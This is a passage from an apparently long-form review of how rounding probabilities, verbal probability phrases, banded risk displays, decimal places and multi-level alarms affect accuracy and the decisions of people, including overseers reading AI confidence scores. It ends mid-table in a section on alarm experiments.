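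The researchers ran the same test on individual forecasters. The average superforecaster could support 11.3 bins. The simplest statistical model gave an estimate of about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and accuracy who had never been a superforecaster.

Accuracy strongly predicted how many bins a person's forecasts supported. A Brier score one standard deviation worse went with about 1.6 fewer bins. People who had answered more questions supported more bins. An hour of training added about 0.7 of a bin, and working in a team added about 0.4. The project assigned training and teams at random, so these two effects are causal. Education, numeracy, and scores on tests of abstract reasoning and thinking style made no detectable difference. People who habitually gave fine-grained numbers rather than multiples of ten supported no more bins than people who used multiples of ten.

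A test that finds no loss from rounding may simply have too little data, so 11.3 should not be read as the point where a superforecaster's digits become noise. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, a standard one-sided test of the average loss needs roughly $50B^2$ independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from rounding into $B$ equal bins. That is about 2,500 forecasts for seven bins, 5,000 for ten and 500,000 for a hundred. With only a few hundred resolved questions, even a perfect forecaster would seem to gain nothing from using single percentages. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying they can't tell how much people who answered more questions had gained from practice and how much they had just supplied more data.

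*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a 2020 essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues against rounding probabilities. Nobody can reliably tell a 42% event from a 43% one, but events given 43% may still happen slightly more often, and rounding discards that difference. It also seems more plausible that people's margin of error shrinks gradually as they improve than that they think in equally spaced levels that grow in number. If so, there is no level of detail below which everything is noise. The essay recommends giving the exact number and saying how stable it is, for example 12%, with an expected shift of six points after five more hours of work.

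I find no flaw in the statistical point, 

but the essay's further claim that rounding should never improve accuracy is too strong. It did improve the extreme forecasts of ordinary volunteers, because those forecasts were overconfident.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

Forum writers have also proposed replacing the rounding test. Equal bins treat 96% and 99.99999% as close together, although the odds are 24 to 1 for the first and ten million to 1 for the second. In small samples, rounding also makes the score rise or fall erratically, depending on which forecasts happen to move towards the truth.

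The alternative is to convert each probability to log-odds, add random noise, convert it back and score the result, increasing the noise until the average score drops by a set amount. Forecasts count as precise if a little noise is enough to cause that drop. In data from the tournament and two forecasting websites, the average logarithmic score dropped by 0.01 when the noise had a total width of between 1.2 and 1.5. Noise with a width of 1.2 can turn 50% into anything from 35% to 65%, and 2% into anything from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

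Unfortunately, this version of the method doesn't measure whether the digits carry information. For a forecast with log-odds $\ell$ and an outcome $o$ of 0 or 1, the logarithmic score is

$$o\,\ell - \ln(1 + e^{\ell})$$

Noise that averages zero doesn't change the average of the first term, so the whole loss comes from the second term, which doesn't contain the outcome. Forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 would therefore tolerate a width of about 1.2 whether they came from an excellent forecaster or a random number generator. Using the Brier score would take outcomes into account, but somebody would still have to decide how large a drop to allow.

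### Accuracy and decisions

These tests all measure how accurate forecasts are, not how they affect decisions. Like the bank with its cutoff at 0.1, a minister who acts on anything above 50% would lose nothing from the two bins, however much they worsen the Brier score. Friedman and colleagues accept that a few percentage points often won't change a decision, but they reply that officials make many such decisions, and that the points will matter in some of them, though nobody knows in advance which.

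For rare events, the Brier score can have the opposite problem and understate a serious loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but adds nothing on the coin flips, improves the average score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. A display that wiped out all that skill would worsen the score by only about 0.024.

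The tournament also collected only numerical forecasts, which the researchers rounded afterwards. People who have to choose between "low", "moderate" and "high" from the start might think about the question differently, and the data can't show whether they would do better or worse. Friedman and colleagues answer that an analyst has to place a judgment somewhere on the number line before choosing a phrase. They add that an experiment with phrases would be hard to score, because "high confidence" might mean 70% or 90%.

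### From human forecasters to AI systems

The same mathematics applies to rounding an AI system's scores. The better calibrated the scores are, the more accuracy they lose when rounded, provided that they also separate likely cases from unlikely ones within each bin. If an operator improves a system's calibration, a three-level display that used to be harmless may therefore considerably reduce accuracy.

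AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the tournament forecasters who lost a lot of accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters. Rounding evenly spread, calibrated forecasts to two equal levels would worsen their score by almost exactly that difference of 0.020. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which combines several independent runs and then recalibrates the result, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same institute's benchmark. In *The copier line*, a 2026 reanalysis of the benchmark's questions from prediction markets, one AI entry scored slightly above the superforecaster median.

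Recent work on language models has mostly examined how coarsely they state their confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Rounding those 100s to the middle of the top third, about 83, would make them more accurate, as it would the officials' 90%.

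Dai and Wang also varied the response scale, which the tournament had not done. All the models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale, and worst on a 0 to 5 scale. The gains from the 0 to 20 scale were modest. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that the confidence captures everything the model's accuracy allows. Part of the pattern may come from the measure, which splits the answers at a confidence of 0.9 or 0.95, because only the top value on the 0 to 5 scale lies above either threshold.

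When a model states a round number, an operator may still be able to recover a finer one. A language model assigns a probability to every digit it might write next, and an operator with access to these probabilities can average over the digits instead of using only the one the model writes. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecaster built on this idea. Its Brier score was 0.186, 19% better than that of the same model used on its own, though other parts of the system also differed.

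*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how finer-grained confidence can help an automatic rule. Qwen3-32B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the rule set aside the answers with the lowest confidence. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. When the rule set aside 23.6% of the answers, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach a target of 98%, it had to move to the next available value and set aside 39.7%. Averaging over the digits produced at least 630 different values, and the rule then met the target by setting aside 28.1%.

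## Words for probability in intelligence and climate reports

Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament forecasts into official phrases and gave each phrase a fixed value, the midpoint of its bin. But someone who reads "likely" in a report has to choose a value themselves, and it may not be the one the writer meant.

The best-known example dates from February 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, assessed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". President Kennedy took this as optimistic, according to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the rounding study. General David Gray, who wrote the report, had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". Later accounts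 put the planners' own estimate at about 30%. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days of their landing at the Bay of Pigs in April.

The phrase may not have been the only thing that misled Kennedy. The same summary gave a "favorable assessment" of the odds of initial military success and said that ultimate success would depend on a popular uprising or reinforcements. The Chiefs were also assessing an earlier version of the plan, which called for a landing near the town of Trinidad. Still, "30%" would have been hard to mistake for good odds.

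### The official phrase lists

The seven official phrases in the rounding study come from *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued to US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts are to express likelihood with one of these phrases or an approved synonym. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also uses seven phrases. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reproduces the version that applied to the IPCC's 2007 report. The table also includes the list used by Britain's Defence Intelligence, taken from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

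| US Directive 203 | IPCC | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain, 95–99% | virtually certain, over 99% | almost certain, over 90% |
| very likely, 80–95% | very likely, over 90% | very likely, 75–85% |
| likely, 55–80% | likely, over 66% | likely, 55–70% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | about as likely as not, 33–66% | realistic possibility, 25–50% |
| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, under 33% | unlikely, 15–20% |
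| very unlikely, 5–20% | very unlikely, under 10% | highly unlikely, under 10% |
| almost no chance, 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely, under 1% | (none) |

A 60% chance is "likely" on both intelligence lists but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A 30% chance, like the one in 1961, is "unlikely" on the American list and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British list has no phrase for 87%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

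### What readers take the phrases to mean

Budescu and colleagues showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the intended probability and its lowest and highest possible values. One group saw only the sentences, a second could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each probability phrase.

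In the two groups without printed ranges, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range, generally on the side nearer to 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely", officially over 90%, to mean less than 70%. Printing the range reduced the misreadings from 53% to 41% and lowered the median reading of "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, still above the official maximum of 10%. Even with the ranges printed, half the participants put some of the phrases in the wrong order, compared with 64% without them. The wording of the test sentences may have caused some of these errors. The researchers had reworded four sentences to balance the phrases, and some became double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent.

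*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that found the same pattern outside Illinois, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When they had only the table to consult, 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" fell within the official range. Printing the range in the sentence raised these shares to 32% and 37%, so most estimates were still outside it.

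The IPCC could instead change the ranges to fit what people already think the phrases mean. Ho and colleagues worked out such ranges from the answers of about 340 Americans, putting each boundary where one phrase began to fit better than its neighbour. "Very likely" then starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of 90%. British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges about a quarter of the time and within the new ones 40% to 50% of the time. Some of this gain comes from making the ranges wider, which also makes the phrases less informative. The new range for "very likely" covers at least 25 percentage points instead of 10.

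Intelligence professionals also disagree about what the phrases mean. When Ho and colleagues compared 27 British analysts' readings with several lists, the readings matched the ranges of the analysts' own service 56% of the time and the American ranges 53% of the time. Another 34 analysts, from Canada, gave nearly the same meaning to "very likely" and "almost certainly", which are separate official levels. Their best values for the two phrases averaged 82.9% and 83.5%.

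How people read a probability phrase also depends on how common they think the event is. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a test on weather forecasters, whose official rules reserved "chance" for a 30% to 50% probability of rain. On medical questions, the same forecasters took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained to mean 39% on average, but a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. A bank's analysts might similarly take "high" to mean a lower probability for a rare kind of fraud than for a common one.

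The phrase may be unnecessary when readers can see the numerical range. In an online experiment, 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 civilians would survive. The forecast used NATO's list, in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. People who saw only the phrase gave a median estimate of about 50% for both terms. Those who also saw the range told the two apart much better, and those who saw the range alone did just as well. About one in nine people in the phrase-only group answered 50% with almost no margin on either side, as if the phrase had no numerical meaning for them. The forecast's mention of "half" the civilians may have prompted that answer.

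In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed a separate experiment on intelligence phrases using a more lenient measure of agreement. They reached the same conclusion as the original study, that the agencies' current methods fail to get writers and readers to understand the phrases in the same way.

### Few levels, and levels that shift

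A list of probability phrases loses information because it has few levels, like any coarse display, and because readers disagree about what each level means. A labelled bin such as "high, 80 to 95%" has only the first problem if readers go by the numbers.

The Brier score allows a rough comparison of the two losses. Suppose that calibrated probabilities are spread evenly over a bin of width $w$ with midpoint $m$. Readers' values for the phrase average $r$, with a standard deviation of $s$. Replacing the exact probabilities with the readers' values then adds, on average,

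$$\frac{w^2}{12} + (r-m)^2 + s^2$$

The first term is the usual error from rounding. The second comes from any misreading that readers share, and the third from disagreement among them. The table applies this breakdown to the US ranges, using the British analysts' readings from Ho and colleagues.

| Phrase | Rounding | Shared misreading | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely (20–45%) | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.077 |
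| likely (55–80%) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| very likely (80–95%) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Disagreement over what "likely" means adds about seven times as much error as rounding does, and for "unlikely" it adds about fifteen times as much. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they come from about 25 people who had no reason to follow the US list, and some of the spread must come from careless answers. But if the true spread were half as large, disagreement would still add more error than rounding for all three phrases.

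The small loss of accuracy from rounding the tournament forecasts to seven official phrases is therefore a best case, which occurs when readers know the range for each phrase and use it. Software meets this condition because a programmer can set "likely" to 67.5% once, and every later calculation will use that value.

### People send words but want numbers

Wallsten and Budescu report a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, while 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third held both preferences. Erev and Cohen found the same pattern in a 1990 study in which basketball experts gave opinions about coming events and other people used those opinions to make decisions. The experts preferred to give their opinions in words, but most of the decision-makers wanted numbers, and 47% of the decision-makers preferred to give words and receive numbers.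 Hardly anyone in either study wanted the reverse.

Those who preferred words found them easier and more natural, and those who preferred numbers found them more precise. An AI system that has already calculated a probability saves no effort by turning it into a phrase, so only the receiver's preference matters, and that favours numbers. (Language models that hedge in ordinary sentences are a different case.)

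In an experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988), 20 people between them used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities, shown as sectors on a wheel of chance. They also used their own phrases less consistently than they used numbers.

This variety affects choices less than one might expect. Decision theorists have long recommended numbers for important decisions, but Wallsten and Budescu conclude that this advice "is not uniformly correct". When people estimated probabilities themselves, they were about as accurate in words as in numbers, although one study found somewhat more overconfidence with words when answers at the midpoint were excluded.

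Differences in how people read probability phrases affect their behaviour. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, people bid for lotteries whose chances a separate forecaster had described in words or numbers. Their bids were generally consistent with their own readings of the forecaster's phrases. If one bidder takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%, their fair bids for a 10-dollar prize differ by two dollars. The average over many bidders may still be about right, but a bank would notice if two analysts handled the same alert differently.

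### The case for words

Many people worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anything from 35% to 95%. Obama wondered whether such figures "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". Friedman found overconfidence among national security officials, which gives this worry some support. But replacing an overconfident 90% with "very likely" doesn't correct the overconfidence, and it makes the estimate harder to check afterwards.

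The bin Laden case also shows that one phrase can cover very different estimates. The CIA first told Obama there was a "strong possibility" that bin Laden was in the compound, a phrase on none of the official lists. When Obama pressed the agency to be more explicit, one official gave 95% and the deputy director, Michael Morell, gave 60%. Morell said the agency's mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons had made him sceptical of circumstantial evidence. Friedman and colleagues add that nobody can call a number too precise without first measuring how finely analysts can judge probabilities.

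A more serious argument for words is that a probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and an analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign government might also give that government a 50% chance of falling. Directive 203 therefore has analysts describe their confidence in the basis for a judgment separately from its likelihood, and forbids them to put both in the same sentence. A 2007 US estimate had combined the two, judging "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough uranium for a weapon within a certain period.

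This use of "confidence" could easily confuse someone overseeing an AI system. A confidence score is a probability, so in the directive's terms it expresses likelihood. An overseer with an intelligence background might read "high confidence" on an alert as a comment on the evidence, but would be much less likely to misread "87% likely to be fraud".

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates the likelihoods in its climate reports using two different schools of statistics. He argues that the IPCC's likelihood phrases therefore express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method. On that view, a bare "92%" would overstate what the calculation shows, though readers could misread the IPCC's official ranges in the same way.

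A numerical range can convey some of the quality of the evidence. Budescu recommends that the IPCC print a range with every phrase and narrow it when the evidence allows, for example from "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)". In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower ranges became more precise themselves, and their own range for "very likely" was 11 points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. But a range beside a phrase can either define the phrase or state how uncertain the estimate is, and the reader may not know which. A range with no phrase attached avoids this ambiguity. *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively* (Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu, 2021) criticises the whole practice of defining phrases by ranges.

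Words also make it easier for a group to agree on a text. Budescu and colleagues accept that phrases help the IPCC's authors bridge their differences, but suspect that readers often disagree more about what a phrase means than the authors disagreed about the probability.

Some practitioners find the official lists cumbersome. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough, and notes that the best work often happens in a quick email or phone call. The writer also says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the official list, and defines that phrase in brackets as less than 30% of the time.

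The word "likely" may well be enough for deciding whether to make a phone call, but it is little help in deciding whether a chance of success justifies the costs. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe vague assessments of probability as common and deliberate in national security. Their example is General McChrystal's report on sending more troops to Afghanistan. They thought the key question was whether the troops would improve the odds enough to justify the expected costs, and the report did not explicitly address it.

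## Displays with more or fewer steps: stock purchases, risk maps and decimal places

Readers disagree about what phrases mean, so phrase lists can't show how the number of steps alone affects people's decisions. An experimenter has to vary the number of steps while keeping the form of the display the same.

### Buying stocks

Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, ran three experiments with a simulated stock market in which people saw how likely a stock was to be profitable and decided what to buy. The experimenters varied the form of that information (blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers, or combinations of these) and the number and size of the steps into which they divided the probabilities. People performed better with more steps, but the form made little difference.

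Finer steps also changed how people bought stocks. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2023) describe buyers shown icons as more cautious than those shown numbers, because they spread their risk over many small purchases. As the steps got finer, the icon group made fewer and larger purchases, much like the number group. This may be because a coarse display makes the best stocks look the same as merely good ones.

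To see how much this can matter, suppose a buyer can pick one of ten stocks, whose probabilities of profit are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The buyer picks the stock with the highest level shown, choosing at random if several tie.

| Equal steps | Chance that the chosen stock is profitable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 9 | 90% |
| Exact probabilities | 91% |

Finer steps help more with comparing options than with a single yes-or-no decision, though most of the gain comes from the first six steps. Exact scores helped the bank choose 50 payments out of 300 because it had to compare them. A buyer who also decides how much to spend can use more steps because there are many possible actions.

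In a fourth experiment, people produced membership functions for three of the display formats to show how they interpreted them. A membership function shows how well a particular icon, phrase or number fits each probability from 0 to 1. For example, the curve for "likely" might start rising at 50%, peak at 70% and fall after 90%. The curves were very similar across people and formats, and their shapes closely followed the intended meanings.

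Readers of climate reports agreed much less, possibly because people interpret what they read about heat waves and flu shots using expectations they don't have about a stock in a game. Buyers comparing stocks can also do well just by getting the order right, which seems to be easy. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, people could sort and rank degraded or blended icons that stood for different levels of uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile.

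### Leaving a cabin in a wildfire

In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) at Sandia National Laboratories varied the number of steps in a risk display for a yes-or-no decision. They ran three online experiments with 96, 72 and 80 people. Participants imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire and decided 135 times whether to stay or leave. Each time, a sentence or a map gave the probability that the cabin would burn, using three, six or nine bands. A sentence might give the risk as "10–40%" in the coarsest version and "30–40%" in the finest.

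A correct decision earned five cents, leaving cost two, and staying in a cabin that burned cost ten. If $p$ is the probability of burning, leaving earns $5p - 2$ cents on average and staying earns $5(1-p) - 10p$. Leaving is therefore better when

$$5p - 2 > 5 - 15p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 0.35$$

All three sets of bands had a boundary at 40%, just above this threshold. With any of the sets, a perfect reader of the sentences could follow the same rule, staying when the band was below 40% and leaving when it was above, so this reader could not have earned more with nine bands than with three.

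The number of bands made little difference to how often real participants left after reading a sentence. With maps, they left less often when there were nine bands than when there were three in all three experiments, but the effect was small. Matzen and Tuft's supplement to *Transparent Risks* gives the overall effect of the number of bands as 0.014 in the first experiment and 0.012 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the variation in behaviour a factor accounts for.

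Most of the drop came from maps that showed lower risks in a more transparent colour. In the first experiment, when these maps had nine bands, people left significantly less often with them than with sentences at every risk level from 20–30% to 60–70%. Changing the colour from blue to orange made no significant difference, and adding black borders between the bands helped only slightly.

Matzen and colleagues could not determine why. Nine shades of one transparent colour are harder to tell apart than three, and faint colours may look safe. Bisantz, Stone and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Representations of Meta-Information*, found that people could rank levels shown by transparency, brightness or saturation, but the order that seemed natural depended on the task and on the contrast with the background. An operator who adds levels to a colour-coded alert should check that people can still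 read the colours.

### When finer information leads people astray

The wide map bands also showed more than the sentences did, because people could see where in the band the cabin stood. They were less likely to leave if the cabin was near the outer, safer edge. Readers of the sentences saw only the range and seem to have relied on its upper end, so they left more often.

Using the cabin's position was sensible, but between 40% and 70% it could only make decisions worse, because leaving was the better choice throughout that band. It did so for anyone whose tipping point was too high, which the 2023 experiments suggest was common. Those experiments used the same payoffs, and only four of the 98 participants had the same tipping point for every display. One of the four left at 40% or more, the best rule for the risks shown, and the other three waited until 50%.

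The next table gives the expected loss over 135 decisions, compared with perfect decisions based on exact probabilities. It assumes that risks are spread evenly from 10% to 100% and that people act on the average of each band.

| What the person sees | Loss, leaving above 35% | Loss, leaving above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0 cents | 34 cents |
| Nine bands | 4 cents | 34 cents |
| Six bands | 4 cents | 60 cents |
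| Three bands | 4 cents | 4 cents |

Three bands help a person whose tipping point is too high, because "40–70%" averages 55%, which is enough to make them leave the cabin. With exact probabilities, they follow the wrong tipping point exactly. They do worst with six bands, because "40–55%" averages only 47.5%, so they stay.

A coarse display can therefore help someone who has the wrong threshold, provided that the operator knows the right one and puts a boundary between steps near it. Matzen and colleagues didn't test this directly. They compared how often people left under each display, and leaving more often isn't always better. Bonuses across all three experiments averaged \$1.59, compared with roughly \$1.95 for a perfect reader.

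The 2023 experiments also included much smaller steps. In the first, 50 people saw risks as a number out of 10 or out of 100, or as a grid of 10 or 100 icons with some marked as burning. When the icons were in order, people left less often with 100 icons than with 10. The risk was identical, so the finer grid seems to have lowered the perceived risk without adding any information. Earlier medical research had found a similar effect, apparently because people noticed the greater number of unharmed figures in the larger grid.

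In the second experiment, 48 other people saw grids of 100 icons with risks just above or below each multiple of ten. With ordered icons, they left 25% of the time when the risk was 38% or 39%, and 42% of the time when it was 41% or 42%. Some increase is natural near a tipping point, but 17 percentage points is a lot when the risk rises by only about three. The payoffs favoured leaving in all four cases, so the difference in risk should not have affected the decision. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent would have removed that difference by showing 40% each time.

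People took only about two seconds per decision, so these results describe quick impressions. The results are also mostly about pictures, and an analyst who reads the number "41%" may react differently.

### Decimal places, belief and memory

Many confidence scores appear as plain numbers, and the easiest way to make them coarser is to remove decimal places. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of decimal places with 3,422 American adults. Participants answered questions on a mock website, which ignored their answers and showed each person a randomly assigned lifetime risk of kidney cancer with up to three decimals. The possible numbers were 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% and 2.133% for half the participants, and 2%, 1.9%, 1.87% and 1.867% for the other half.

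Participants rated the estimate, then saw a second one with a different number of decimals. After an unrelated survey that took a median of about ten minutes, they were asked without warning to recall both numbers.

| Decimals | Found it highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
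| 3 | 42% | 43% | 94% |

Whole numbers did best on all three measures, but the differences in belief were small. The average rating on a six-point scale fell from 4.35 with no decimals to 4.19 with three, about an eighth of the standard deviation. Exact recall dropped sharply, which is unsurprising because 2.133 has four digits to remember. That drop would rarely matter, since someone who remembers 2.133% as "about 2%" has kept the useful information. The last column is a fairer test, and decimals lowered those results by at most a couple of percentage points.

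Decimals also made the risk feel slightly larger. On a slider from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.21 for the whole number and 0.26 for three decimals. Whether the decimals had raised or lowered the number made no detectable difference.

Witteman and colleagues recommend whole numbers for risk calculators, with one decimal place where needed to show a difference between two risks. That exception matters for rare events, because 0.1% and 0.4% both round to 0%. The results support showing a score of 0.8734 as "87%" rather than "87.34%". They are not evidence for rounding further to "about 90%" or replacing the number with "high", because every participant saw a number close to 2%.

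### Do precise figures make a source look competent?

People may take the digits in an exact score as a sign of quality. Witteman and colleagues give a real example of why this would be a mistake. A 55-year-old woman who used two online calculators to check her risk of breast cancer over the next ten years could get 2.1% from one and 5.05399% from the other. The second figure has five decimal places, but it is more than twice the first.

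In the experiment, decimals made no significant difference to how accurate or scientific people thought their first estimate was. A small effect appeared only when they compared two estimates side by side. Then 20% thought the one with more decimals was more scientific, 11% chose the one with fewer, and 69% saw no difference. Similarly, 17% thought the one with more decimals was more accurate, and 13% chose the one with fewer. However, slightly more people found the estimate with fewer decimals more believable.

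People who had answered a questionnaire of 17 questions instead of 11 also rated the estimate as slightly more accurate, although it was just as random.

Precise numbers may influence people even when they don't impress them. Witteman and colleagues cite a study in which home buyers made offers closer to the asking price when that price was more precise. If overseers treat confidence scores the same way, they might make smaller adjustments to "87.34%" than to "about 90%" when they have evidence against the score, which would encourage over-reliance. But a precise house price can be a sign that the seller has thought carefully about it, whereas software can print four decimal places even if no one has checked that the first is accurate. Overseers who know this may discount the extra digits.

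### What an overseer has in common with a stock buyer

More steps helped in the stock task under favourable conditions. People made repeated choices with known payoffs, had no reason to distrust the probabilities and had nothing else to do. Overseers of AI systems usually make repeated choices too. A fraud analyst, for example, may judge hundreds of payments a week, but may not get prompt feedback. Participants in the wildfire experiments learned at once whether the cabin had burned, whereas a bank may not find out for weeks that a payment it let through was fraudulent.

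Payoffs are often unclear at work, and stating them may not be enough. In the 2023 experiments, the costs stayed on the screen throughout, but only one of the 98 participants consistently followed the best rule. A bank that has worked out its threshold would probably do better to show it next to the score ("87%, block above 10%") than to add digits to the score.

Experimenters can also make outcomes match the probabilities they state. In the 2024 wildfire experiments, when the stated risk was 10–20%, the cabin burned in 2 out of 15 trials. An AI system's scores are not guaranteed to match outcomes in this way. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier wildfire study in which people made the correct decision more often with numbers than with maps, but less often when they were under time pressure. Operators who handle alarms alongside other work have limited attention and face that pressure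 all the time.

The kind of decision matters too. An analyst who accepts or rejects one payment at a time is like the person in the cabin, while one who picks the most suspicious payments from a long list is closer to the stock buyer. But if software has sorted that list by exact score, the analyst benefits from the fine steps without reading them.

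## Alarms with two, three, four and five levels

Unlike the stock buyers and cabin owners, people who work with alarms usually have another job to do at the same time, such as flying an aircraft or running a chemical plant, and only seconds to decide whether to interrupt it. Most alarm systems measure how far something departs from normal but show only a green or red light.

### Why operators ignore alarms

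Designers usually set the cut between green and red low, so that the system misses almost nothing. The price is a large number of false alarms. What matters to the operator is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the event is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a bank's detector flags 95% of frauds and 5% of legitimate payments. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, 10,000 payments include 200 frauds. The detector flags 190 frauds and 490 legitimate payments, so only 28% of its alarms are true. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) cites an estimate that the share is often below 10% in practice.

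Operators who keep getting false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. But ignoring alarms that are mostly false isn't always a mistake. An operator with no other information should respond to every alarm or to none, depending on whether the share of alarms that are true is above the decision threshold. If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the operator should ignore every alarm when fewer than half are true. At the bank, where the threshold is 10%, the analyst should act on every alarm in the example above.

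Many people do something in between, called probability matching. If 80% of alarms are true, they respond to about 80% of them. Since they can't tell which ones are true, they ignore 20% of the true alarms and respond to 80% of the false ones, so they get 32% of their decisions wrong. If they responded to every alarm, they would get only 20% wrong.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied the share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value) from 10% to 90% in four experiments with 256 participants. When people could not check an alarm and at most half the alarms were true, most people ignored a significant number of alarms. The share of people who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% when half the alarms were true to 90% when nine in ten were.

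### Alarms that show how likely the event is

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has several levels for different probabilities of a real event. Operators can then save their effort for the alerts most likely to be true. The original test had only four participants, and the extra levels only helped them respond to alerts when their other task was hard.

Designers usually keep the low threshold of an ordinary alarm and split the alerts above it into yellow warnings and red alarms. This doesn't improve the detector, but it shows the operator more of what the detector measured. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people with a two-level system responded to about 70% of its alarms, 43% of which were true. People with three levels responded to 99% of the red alarms, 88% of which were true, and to 31% of the yellow warnings, 29% of which were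 true. They ignored more alerts overall, but the ones they ignored were mostly false. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) reported a similar pattern, particularly when the workload was high, in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*.

### The same 68 alerts in two, three and four levels

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added a fourth level. They asked 44 master's students to run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. Meanwhile, about six containers a minute passed through an automatic quality check. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to click a repair button. They lost 2 points each time they repaired a sound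 container or let a faulty one pass.

The students first practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every mistake, and then learned what share of each kind of alert was true. In the main test, 30 of the 100 containers were faulty. Each student used one of three alarm systems, which presented alerts in different forms but had equally good detectors and gave 68 alerts each. The numbers of faulty containers below follow from the published predictive values.

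| Alarm system | Alert | Number | Faulty | Positive predictive value | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | red | 68 | 29 | 0.43 | 38 |
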